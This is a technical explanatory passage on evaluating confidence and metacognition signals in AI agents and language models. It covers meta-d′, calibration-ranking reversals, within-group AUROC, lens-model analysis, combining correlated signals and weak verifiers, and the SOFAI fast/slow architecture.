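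Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates how well a signal distinguishes two outcomes from how readily it fires. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, and that the signal fires when the evidence passes a threshold. The evidence follows one normal distribution for successes and another for failures, with the same spread. The sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

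d′ = z(share of one outcome on which the signal fires) − z(share of the other)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. For ease, d′ is 0.48 − (−0.25), or 0.74. For the alarm, it is −0.84 − (−1.58), which is also 0.74. Under this model the two signals are equally sensitive and differ only in that the alarm has a much stricter threshold. Making the alarm fire more often would lower its likelihood ratio and raise its resolution. This conclusion assumes equal spread, which can't be tested with a signal that only fires or doesn't.

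The same idea helps separate a model's ability to do a task from its ability to judge its own answers. A model that is good at a task usually has clearer evidence to base its confidence on, so the AUROC of its confidence can be higher on that task than on another even if it is no better at using the evidence.

Psychologists correct for this with meta-d′. They measure how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, then calculate the d′ that an ideal observer would need on the original task to produce the same confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the person's actual d′ gives their metacognitive efficiency, or M-ratio. A value of 1 means the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence available for the original decision, and 0.7 means they reflect only part of it.

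*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied this to three language models. The models decided whether a text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. Each cell in the table gives the M-ratio, then the AUROC.

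| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Spoken or written | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.55 |

DeepSeek's AUROC falls from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the last, but this doesn't show a collapse in self-knowledge, because its d′ also falls, from 3.24 to 1.26, and its M-ratio does not change significantly. AUROC and M-ratio can even give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second, but a lower M-ratio.

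An operator deciding whether to rely on DeepSeek's confidence for the missing-word task should still look at the AUROC, which at 0.57 is close to chance however efficiently the model uses its evidence. The M-ratio is more useful to a developer deciding whether to improve the model's confidence or its performance on the task.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether models change their threshold when the prompt describes one answer as risky. On the first task, GPT-5's threshold was 0.25 when the prompt did not mention risk. It moved to −0.63 or 0.93 depending on which answer was described as risky, without a clear change in d′. On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ varied by up to 41% between prompts, so threshold and accuracy were less clearly separated.

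### Limits of the M-ratio

The M-ratio relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and recent psychology research has found that it is not fully independent of task performance or of a general tendency towards high confidence. The M-ratio also needs a task with two possible answers. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that a model always gives an answer to an open-ended question, so there is no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. If the evaluator calculates d′ from confidence and correctness instead, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does.

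*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. The M-ratio was higher for every model when the confidence scale ran from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100. However, Dai and Wang calculate d′ from confidence and correctness, so their figures may not measure efficiency in the usual sense.

Cacioli's alternative is to measure how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is correct, as a share of the total uncertainty:

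information share = I(correctness; confidence)/H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, and I is the mutual information between correctness and confidence. The formula doesn't assume normal distributions and works for any type of question. It equals the skill score for the logarithmic score when each reading is mapped to its observed success rate. Its value for the ease signal is 5.8%.

Cacioli calculated the new measure for four small language models on trivia questions, using the average log probability of each answer's tokens as the confidence. It ranged from 15% for Gemma-2 to 30% for the base version of Llama-3. Models that scored higher on it gained more accuracy from withholding the less confident half of their answers, with a rise of 26 points for the base Llama-3 and 17 for Gemma-2. AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, so the new measure did not change any conclusion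 here.

Errors in judging the answers had a much larger effect. They make the measured accuracy wrong, so adjusting for it can't work. An earlier version of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli then found that the automatic scorer often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a partial correction, the correlation weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and was zero on another.

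### Comparing models with different accuracy

Calibration scores also depend on accuracy, which matters when someone uses them to choose between models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, begin with a model that has accuracy a and gives the same confidence q to every answer:

ECE = |a − q|

Brier score = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Suppose two models always state 90% confidence, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Their ECEs are 0.10 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.17 and 0.33. The first model looks much better calibrated, although both state the same confidence on every question.

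The result extends to varied confidence. Let μ₁ be a model's average confidence when it is right and μ₀ its average when it is wrong. If two models share the same distribution of confidence for right answers and for wrong ones, and both are overconfident at every level, then

difference in ECE = difference in accuracy × (1 − μ₁ + μ₀)

With μ₁ = 0.9 and μ₀ = 0.8, a lead of 20 points in accuracy reduces ECE by 0.18.

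To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers compared eight pairs of models on five datasets. Some pairs were models of different sizes, and others were the same model with more or less reasoning. Across the 40 comparisons, the differences in accuracy and ECE had a correlation of −0.67 (95% interval −0.81 to −0.45). The more accurate model usually had the lower ECE, and its advantage in ECE tended to be larger when its lead in accuracy was larger.

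They propose three ways to match the models before comparing them:

- **By question.** Keep only the questions that both models answer correctly or both answer wrongly. This kept 78% of the questions in the median comparison and at least 55% in every one.
- **By overall accuracy.** Keep every answer but weight the more accurate model's answers to match the other's accuracy. To bring 80% down to 60%, each correct answer gets a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and each wrong answer a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2.
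- **By candidate answer.** Ask both models to rate the same pool of answers, which contains one from each model. This also reveals whether a model favours its own answer.

Matching often changed which model looked better calibrated. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: a stated percentage, the probability the model assigns to its answer being true, and the share of ten repeated answers that agree. The model with the lower raw ECE kept its lead under all three types of matching in only 28% of the resulting 120 comparisons. Depending on the method, up to 53% of rankings between small and large models reversed, as did up to 65% of rankings between models with more and less reasoning. Reversals were much less common when the models' accuracies were within 10 points of each other.

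Yang and colleagues recommend weighting by overall accuracy as the default, but if the weighting reverses the ranking of two models, that doesn't prove the original ranking was wrong. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, and one that is right 60% of the time and always states 65% has an ECE of 0.05. Weighting the first model's answers down to 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.20, so it looks worse calibrated than the second, although its stated confidence exactly matched its actual accuracy.

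This is another case of label shift. The weights change the base rate but leave the readings at their old values, as happened when the agent moved to harder projects with its old map. The weighted results would be fair only if the model would state the same confidence at the lower accuracy. Raw ECE is therefore still the right measure of whether a model's probabilities match its own results. Matching is useful for checking the further claim that one model is better than another at judging its own answers. Questions that both models get wrong are especially informative, because any difference in confidence on them can't come from a difference in results.

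### Base rates hidden inside groups

A record can also contain several base rates. Suppose the 1,000 tasks consist of 500 easy ones, of which 90% succeed, and 500 hard ones, of which 50% succeed. The overall success rate is still 70%. A signal that fires on every easy task and no hard task has an AUROC of 0.738, higher than the 0.643 for ease. But it gives the same reading for every task of a given type, so its AUROC within each type is 0.5.

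The signal's apparent discrimination, an AUROC of 0.738, comes entirely from comparing easy tasks with hard ones. Of the 210,000 pairs of a success and a failure, 85,000 come from tasks of the same type and count as ties. In another 112,500, the success is on an easy task and the failure is on a hard one, so the signal ranks them correctly. It ranks the remaining 12,500 incorrectly.

The choice of reference affects skill in the same way. This signal has a Brier skill of 19% against a constant forecast of 70%, but zero against a table that lists the success rate of each task type.

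Weather forecasters have the same problem when they pool results from different places and seasons. Hamill and Juras (2006) point out in *Measuring forecast skill* that many standard scores rest on the implicit assumption that an event is about equally common in all the samples. If it is not, they argue, forecasts get credit for skill that really comes from differences in climate. A forecast that always predicts rain in a wet town and sunshine in a dry one would score well without using any information about the day's weather.

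Pooling can also hide a useful signal. Suppose a signal fires on 40% of successes and 20% of failures among easy tasks, and on 80% of successes and 60% of failures among hard ones. Its AUROC is 0.60 within each type. When the two types are pooled, the AUROC falls to 0.505, because the signal fires more often on the hard tasks, which fail more often.

The remedy is to calculate AUROC within each group and then average the results. The right groups depend on the decision. If a team is deciding which tasks to give the agent, differences between task types matter, although a table of past success rates may already show them. If the team has already chosen a task and wants to know whether the current attempt is going well, it has to compare attempts at the same task.

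### An agent trained to predict its own failures

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, makes these comparisons for an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. The main test was ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text. With each action, the agent wrote a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole attempt would succeed.

Training used reinforcement learning on these attempts. In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Every step was labeled with the final outcome Y of its attempt. The reward for a confidence c included a term based on the Brier score, 1 − (c − Y)². The algorithm compared each attempt with the average for the same task and reinforced the steps that did better. Hathidara trained four versions, varying this reward. A control version received no reward for calibration, only for writing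 its confidence in the right format.

The confidence of a step can be higher in successful attempts for three reasons. The task may be easy, the attempt may be going well, or the step may come at a revealing point in the attempt. Four versions of AUROC separate these explanations:

| Comparison | What it compares | Before training | Four trained versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, first three steps | Steps from any successful attempt with steps from any failed one | 0.689 | 0.737–0.790 |
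| Between tasks, first three steps | The average confidence for each task | 0.825 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within task, first three steps | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Matched by depth, all steps | Attempts at the same task, at the same step number | 0.633 | 0.607–0.685 |

Hathidara also scores a baseline that uses only the step number and gives earlier steps higher confidence. Over all steps of the untrained agent's attempts, the baseline had a pooled AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's confidence. The baseline also scored higher than the confidence of all four trained versions. It works because failed attempts last longer, so most late steps belong to failures. The untrained agent succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but those attempts contained only 5.7% of its steps. In the first three steps, where length makes little difference,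 the baseline's AUROC was 0.50.

Training reduced ECE over all steps from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Hathidara notes that much of this improvement is the agent learning the base rate. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, much closer to the 5.7% success rate. Brier scores fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054, but a constant forecast equal to the share of steps from successful attempts, which was between 4.6% and 5.7% across the agents, would also have scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

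The first three steps give better evidence of real improvement. Pooled AUROC rose in all four trained versions, by 0.05 to 0.10, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The control's rise of 0.02 was within its margin of error. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The gain came from the trained agent recognising sooner which tasks it would probably fail. At the first step, before any feedback, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while AUROC within tasks stayed at chance. One likely reason is that all six attempts at a task often had the same outcome. In those cases, training pushed the agent's confidence towards the shared outcome at every step and taught it nothing about how a good attempt differs from a bad one.

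The practical benefit is mostly in timing. If an operator ran only the half of tasks with the highest average confidence over the first three steps, 36% of attempts would succeed with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones. By the third step, the untrained agent already ranked whole tasks about as well as the trained agents did.

Before the experiment, Hathidara chose AUROC within tasks over the first three steps as the main test, and none of the trained versions passed it. Their AUROC fell by an estimated 0.03 to 0.09, but the estimates were based on only 7 to 13 tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, so a moderate gain or loss remains possible. One trained version beat the control on this measure by 0.13, but on only five tasks.

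When Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the comparison within tasks did improve. AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but did not rise over whole attempts. The trained agent's AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.51, about chance, compared with 0.48 before training. The control reached 0.52, so the calibration reward may not have caused the improvement.

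An earlier experiment on recorded attempts shows how misleading pooled AUROC can be. Training raised the pooled AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A simple formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80. After Hathidara removed what these two numbers could predict, the trained agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's were near 0.5. Training had therefore added some information, but with only one recorded attempt per task, Hathidara could not tell whether it concerned the task or the attempt.

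## Measuring each source when several signals are used together

A formula based on little more than the step number predicted the failures of Hathidara's agent better than the agent itself did, though the agent's predictions had seemed good on their own. Any system with several sources needs the same comparison, because an accurate signal may only repeat the information in another.

Solo accuracy, the measure used in the last two sections, is how well a signal predicts outcomes by itself. Added value is how much the predictions improve when the signal joins the others. Influence is how much the system's decisions change when the signal changes. A signal can be high on one of these measures and zero on another. For example, even an accurate alarm has no influence if a coding agent logs it but never acts on it.

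Many systems track only how accurate each source is on its own. Vyborov (2026) describes a group of forecasting agents that share 56,347 hypotheses about the present state of the world, such as that drug reviewers have found no new safety problem with a certain medicine. The system scores each hypothesis by how often the predictions that used it came true. A hypothesis can score high because agents use it on easy questions, or because they usually use it alongside a better one.

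### Two signals that fire on the same tasks

Suppose the coding agent in the worked record also has a "familiarity" signal, which fires when a task resembles earlier ones. Suppose this signal fires on the same 600 tasks as the ease signal. The agent succeeds on 80% of those tasks, and each signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.71.

A common way to combine two signals is to multiply the odds by both likelihood ratios. The odds of success start at 2.33, so when both signals fire, this gives 2.33 × 1.71 × 1.71 = 6.86, a probability of 87%. But these are the same 600 tasks as before, and 80% of them succeed. When neither signal fires, multiplication gives 39%, while the true rate is 55%.

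These errors cancel most of the accuracy gained from the signals. The Brier score is 0.208, compared with 0.195 for ease alone and 0.210 for always predicting 70%. A third copy of the signal would raise it to 0.240, which is worse than using no signal.

Multiplication is correct only if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that among the successes, and separately among the failures, knowing whether one signal fired does not help predict whether the other did. An evaluator can check this by counting how often both fire in each group. Ease and familiarity each fire on 40% of the 300 failures, so if they were independent, both would fire on about 48 of them. Both fire on 120, so they are not conditionally independent.

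The alarm is different. Suppose it overlaps with ease as follows:

| Signals that fire | Tasks | Succeed | Success rate | Rate from multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease only | 550 | 454 | 83% | 82% |
| Ease and alarm | 50 | 26 | 52% | 53% |
| Alarm only | 50 | 14 | 28% | 26% |
| Neither | 350 | 206 | 59% | 59% |

Multiplication works well here because both signals fire on 24 failures and 26 successes, close to the 24 and 27 that independence would predict. When signals are not independent, the evaluator can instead use the observed success rate for each combination, with shrinkage for the rare ones. Ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 combinations, so fitting all the weights together in one logistic regression is more practical.

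### Removing sources and dividing the credit

In an ablation, the evaluator removes a source and measures how much worse the predictions become. If the evaluator maps ease and familiarity jointly to the observed success rates, the Brier score is 0.195. Removing either signal alone leaves it at 0.195, because the other carries the same information. Removing both worsens it to 0.210. A team that tested only single removals might conclude that neither signal was useful and delete both, which would worsen the score by 0.015.

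The evaluator has to refit the map after removing each signal. In the system that multiplies likelihood ratios, removing the familiarity signal improves the score from 0.208 to 0.195, but the fault is in how the system combines the signals.

Shapley values are one way to divide the 0.015 between the two signals. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. The evaluator adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each source contributes when it is added. Ease and familiarity each contribute 0.015 if added before the other and nothing if added after, so each has a Shapley value of 0.0075.

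With the alarm included, the three measures look like this:

| Signal | Improvement in Brier score alone | Added value given the other two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease | 0.0150 | 0 | 0.0072 |
| Familiarity | 0.0150 | 0 | 0.0072 |
| Alarm | 0.0100 | 0.0084 | 0.0090 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.0234, the improvement from using all three signals. The alarm has the highest value, although it is the weakest signal alone. Without familiarity, ease would get 0.0142 and the alarm 0.0092. Adding familiarity, which is a copy of ease, therefore reverses the ranking of ease and the alarm even though neither signal has changed.

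Shapley values are suited to sharing credit, such as splitting a maintenance budget among the teams that built the sources. They are a poor guide to which source to delete, since deleting familiarity would not hurt performance despite its share of 0.0072. To decide what to delete, the evaluator needs each source's added value, recalculated after each deletion. The alarm's added value of 0.0084 has a margin of error of about 0.006 on these 1,000 tasks, and picking the best of many sources by such uncertain estimates exaggerates that source's value.

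### The lens model

Neither ablation with refitting nor Shapley values show how heavily an existing system relies on a signal. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with human judges, and many use Egon Brunswik's lens model. He published his main account of it in 1956. In this model, a judge infers the true state of the world from cues, as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, defines the main terms. A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the true state, and its utilisation is its correlation with the judgment. Achievement is the correlation between the judgment and the true state.

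The usual analysis fits two regressions on the same cues, as *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the judgment:

outcome = Σ βⱼxⱼ + error

judgment = Σ uⱼxⱼ + error

Here xⱼ is the value of cue j, βⱼ is the weight it deserves and uⱼ is the weight the judge gives it. The lens model equation then splits achievement into parts:

achievement = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

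Rₑ is how well the cues predict the outcome, and Rₛ is how well they predict the judgment. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions, so it is high when the judge weights the cues much as the best prediction of the outcome would. C is the correlation between the two regressions' residuals, and it is usually small. In *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013) justify leaving it out by citing earlier research in which it averaged 0.08.

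The equation helps locate a judge's weakness. If Rₑ is 0.6, Rₛ is 0.8, G is 0.5 and C is zero, achievement is 0.24. Making the judge perfectly consistent would raise it only to 0.30, while correcting the weights would raise it to 0.48. Replacing the judge with a regression fitted to the judge's past judgments makes Rₛ equal to 1 but leaves G unchanged. Kaufmann and colleagues found that this replacement improves accuracy, and that the improvement was larger after they corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies' designs.

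Achievement can be very low even for experts. In one of the 31 studies in their analysis, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their judgments and the patients' survival was about zero.

### Valid cues that a model ignores or misreads

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) applied the lens model to language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged whether 300 short German chat messages came from students or from an AI. The cues were 34 properties of the text, such as word length and sentence structure, and they predicted authorship moderately well (Rₑ = 0.56). But most of the models that had undergone post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, had a matching index between −0.49 and −0.61. They treated long words, adjectives and nouns as signs of AI writing, although these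 were more typical of the students in this collection. One model, OLMo 2, had a positive index of 0.37.

The models' activations contained the necessary information, since probes trained on them separated the two kinds of message well, although simple word counts did at least as well. In a related test on hotel reviews, the best single cue to a fake review was first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of −0.33 with genuineness. After post-training, the models did not use this cue and treated long, detailed reviews as genuine, although length and detail had almost no validity (0.03).

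*What Counts as Evidence* (2026) finds a similar gap in 13 language models across 500 scenarios. It separately measures whether a model can identify a piece of evidence when asked directly and how strongly that evidence affects the model's judgment. Models that identified the same evidence relied on it to very different degrees, so asking a system whether it noticed an alarm is a poor test of whether the alarm affects what it does.

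The regressions in the lens model are correlational, as Laubrock notes, and they can't separate the influence of two cues that always agree. When ease and familiarity always agree, no log can show which one the coding agent's controller relies on. The evaluator has to change one reading, leave the other alone and see whether the decision changes. A simple measure of each signal's influence is the share of decisions that change when that signal alone is flipped on a random sample of logged tasks.

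For numerical judgments, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) uses a refined version of this test. The researchers give a model two slightly conflicting cues to the same quantity, one in an image and one in words. If the image indicates 10, the words indicate 12 and the model answers 11.5, the image has a weight of 0.25. They compare this weight with an ideal observer's, which they derive from the model's errors on each cue alone. When errors are independent, each cue's ideal weight is inversely proportional to its error variance. In all six models, the image's weight rose when the ideal weight did. But when the researchers removed a ruler that made the image legible, five models gave the image an average weight of at most 0.07, while the ideal was between 0.02 and 0.20.

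### A module that rewards agreement

Software that combines signals often sets how much influence each one has without measuring its accuracy. One example is the intuition module in *bhava 1.8.0* on Docs.rs, a small library that simulates emotions and personalities. The module takes readings from up to six sources, including memory, simulated gut feelings and brief facial expressions. Its rule is summarized in the documentation as "Two signals = coincidence. Three = intuition."

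The code multiplies a single source's reading by 0.3. If two sources point to the same thing, the result is 0.6 times the stronger reading. With three or more, the result is the geometric mean of the three strongest readings, plus a 20% bonus for each source beyond the third. If every source reads 0.8, the result is 0.24 for one source, 0.48 for two, 0.80 for three and 0.96 for four. The documentation describes this as multiplying strength when three sources agree, but three sources can never produce a result above their strongest reading, because the third source only removes the discount applied to one or two.

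The module ignores repeated readings from one source, but it doesn't check whether different sources share information. If ease, familiarity and two more copies all fired at 0.8 on the same 600 tasks, the result would rise from 0.24 to 0.96 while the success rate stayed at 80%. The copies could also change a decision, because a strength above 0.7 can override the character's conscious reasoning if its confidence in that reasoning is lower. At the default settings, the module scales the result by 0.75, so three copies give 0.60 and four give 0.72. The module would heavily discount an alarm firing alone, although the alarm has the highest likelihood ratio in the worked record.

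These choices may be reasonable for a fictional character. The module keeps no record of outcomes, and its accuracy figures, such as 0.85 for intuition, are constants in the code. Anyone using the design in a real system would have to replace the fixed multipliers with success rates observed for each combination of sources.

### Estimating accuracy when outcomes are missing

When an evaluator has many signals and hardly any outcomes, agreement between the sources can provide some evidence of their accuracy. If three judges work independently and two nearly always agree while the third often differs from both, the third is probably the least accurate.

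Dawid and Skene turned this idea into a general method in 1979, for doctors whose assessments of the same patients differed. The method treats the true outcome as unknown and uses the EM algorithm from the previous section. It starts with a guess at each outcome, such as the majority vote. It uses these guesses to estimate each judge's error rates, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each outcome, giving more weight to judges who seem accurate. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

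This requires at least three yes-or-no sources. Each source has two rates to estimate, how often it fires on successes and how often it fires on failures, and the base rate is also unknown. Two sources therefore leave five unknowns. They can fire in four patterns, but the frequencies of those patterns must add up to 1, so the log provides only three independent numbers. With three sources there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, which is just enough.

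Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two sources can suffice if the evaluator has two populations with different base rates. Each population supplies three numbers, for a total of six, which matches the six unknowns (two base rates and four error rates). For the coding agent, the populations could be an easy project and a hard one. The method requires each signal's error rates to be the same in both populations. The broken tool in the previous section would violate this, because it made the ease signal fire on more of the failures.

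All these methods have to assume that the sources are better than chance, since otherwise successes and failures could swap places. They also assume conditional independence, which is a much more dangerous assumption. For sources 1 and 2, it means that

P(both fire) = b × h₁ × h₂ + (1 − b) × f₁ × f₂

where b is the base rate of success, h is how often a source fires on successes and f is how often it fires on failures.

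Ease, familiarity and the alarm show what happens when the assumption is false. Dawid and Skene's method would infer a hidden outcome to explain why ease and familiarity always agree, and the best explanation is that both signals are always right. The method would estimate that the agent succeeds on exactly the 600 tasks where they fire, which gives a success rate of 60% instead of 70% and an accuracy of 100% for each. The alarm's estimated likelihood ratio for failure would drop from 3.5 to 1.5, because it would be calculated from the alarm's agreement with ease.

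This solution fits the firing patterns exactly, so showing that it is wrong requires a small random sample of real outcomes as well as the signals. In 100 tasks where ease fires, about 20 would be failures that the method had ruled out.

### Combining weak verifiers of a model's answers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of estimation to language models. A model writes 100 answers to a question, and a system called Weaver tries to pick a correct one using up to 33 imperfect verifiers. Each verifier is either a language model prompted to judge answers or a reward model trained to score them.

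Weaver turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote and discards low-quality verifiers. It estimates the base rate of correct answers from a labelled sample of 1% of the data, often five to ten questions. It then searches for error rates that make the formula above match the observed agreement between every pair of verifiers. Finally, it combines the votes using Bayes' rule, as if the verifiers were independent, and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

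The table shows how often each method picked a correct answer. All the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Method | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 41.3% | 69.1% |
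| Weaver | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver's gain over the unweighted average comes partly from weighting and partly from having more verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver led by 2.4 to 10.1 points.

Learning the weights from outcomes requires far more labels. With labels for every answer, weighted combinations beat the unweighted average by up to 11.2 points. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues learned the weights from 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by an average of 20.1%. Agreement between sources is most useful when labels are this scarce.

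Weaver's success doesn't show that its verifiers are independent. The Weaver paper reports diminishing gains from extra verifiers and attributes them to shared biases on hard examples. Double counting does less harm here than it would in a forecast, because Weaver only has to rank the answers to a question. If overlap turned every 80% into 95% and every 60% into 75%, Weaver would still pick the same answers. Anyone using its probabilities as forecasts would still need to calibrate them against outcomes.

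### Weighting sources by their record

If some outcomes are available, the evaluator can weight each source by its past performance. Roger Cooke's classical model, described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), does this for human experts. The experts first answer seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 95% chance of being too high.

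These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. For a calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into these ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score is the p-value of a test of this pattern, which is the probability that a calibrated expert would deviate from it at least as much by chance. With ten seed questions, an expert with 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers in the four ranges scores about 0.68. An overconfident expert with counts of 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002.

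The model also measures informativeness, which is higher when an expert's ranges are narrow compared with a broad reference distribution. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the informativeness, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. Calibration usually affects the weight more than informativeness does. Even if the overconfident expert were three times as informative, the other expert would have more than 100 times the weight. The final forecast is a weighted average of the experts' distributions.

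Averaging is safer than multiplying when sources overlap. Averaging two identical experts gives the opinion they share, whereas multiplying their likelihood ratios would make the forecast more extreme. But the weights in the average still reflect how well each expert does alone, so if a third expert disagrees with the pair, the shared opinion counts twice.

Weights can also fit the seed questions better than they fit new ones. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in 32 studies. When the weights were set on 80% of the seed questions and tested on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. Their advantage came from narrower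 forecasts, and their calibration on the held-out questions was worse than that of equal weights. The result in 26 of 33 studies is therefore a weaker reason to prefer performance weights when the main goal is calibrated probabilities.

### A system that decides when to trust its fast solver

SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), the architecture with fast and slow solvers from the opening section, uses a confidence signal and a record of past results to control an AI system. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, tested it on finding a path through a grid. Each move subtracts 4 points, each broken constraint subtracts 50, and reaching the goal adds 10. The slow solver weighs keeping to the constraints against taking a short route.

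Each time the fast solver proposes a move, the supervising component, called the metacognitive module, first calculates its trust in that solver:

trust = min(confidence, share of the fast solver's past moves that broke no constraint)

The system considers the slow solver if trust is no higher than a risk-aversion setting between 0 and 1, or if the current path is doing worse than usual for that square. If there is enough time, it then compares the reward it expects from each solver and calls the slow one if the expected gain justifies the extra time. It also occasionally replays past paths with the slow solver alone. If the replays are better than the original paths, it becomes more likely to call the slow solver.

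The researchers ran 500 paths on each of ten random grids. They also varied the quality of the fast solver by making it choose some of its moves at random. With a quarter of its moves random, the averages were:

| System | Reward | Time per path |
|---|---|---|
| Fast solver only | −452.6 | 1.3 ms |
| Slow solver only | −208.1 | 235.8 ms |
| SOFAI | −121.5 | 69.6 ms |

SOFAI got a better reward than either solver alone and took less than a third of the slow solver's time. The paper's further experiments support the saving in time but not the gain in reward. Across 60 combinations of settings, SOFAI was faster than the slow solver in 56, but the slow solver alone got a better average reward in 59.

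The influence of the confidence signal is also doubtful. When risk aversion is 1, trust can never exceed it, so the module considers the slow solver at every move, whatever the fast solver's confidence. When risk aversion is 0, trust matters only if it is exactly zero. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues compared these two settings. Raising risk aversion from 0 to 1 cut broken constraints from 1.75 to 0.94 per path and raised the slow solver's share of moves from 22% to 34%. The reward and its standard deviation at a setting of 1 are identical to SOFAI's in the table above, so the main result probably comes from a setting in which confidence had no influence under the published rule.

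At intermediate settings, taking the minimum would discard some of the information in a good signal. If the record is the coding agent's overall success rate of 70%, ease readings of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 would all become 0.70, although the agent succeeds at 80% of those tasks. A reading of 0.40 would stay at 0.40, although the agent succeeds at half of those tasks. A calibration map fitted to past outcomes would avoid both errors.

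SOFAI records which solver made each move, the reward, and whether the move broke a constraint. This is enough to estimate the fast solver's average performance on the moves the module let it make, which may be easier than those the module handed over. The published results do not show whether moves with 90% confidence succeed more often than moves with 60%, or whether confidence adds anything to the solver's past record. The extra experiments vary the path comparison and the replays, but never remove the confidence term. That test would be easy to run in a simulated grid, where the evaluator can also play out the fast solver's rejected moves to see what would have happened.

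Other versions of SOFAI use confidence differently. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) multiplies a move's expected value by the solver's confidence. With negative rewards, this would make uncertain moves look better, since an expected −200 at 50% confidence becomes −100. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) instead compares confidence with a fixed threshold.

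The version in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) checks answers directly instead of using confidence. Its fast solver is a language model that colours graphs or repairs code, and its metacognitive module checks each answer by counting neighbouring points with different colours or by running tests. If the answer is wrong, the module returns the errors for another attempt, and it calls a slower reasoning model if the attempts keep failing. When such a check is easy to run and reliable, it is better than any calibrated signal. A signal is still needed when the outcome arrives too late to guide the decision, as when code passes its tests but is reverted a week later.

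## How well language models' confidence signals predict outcomes

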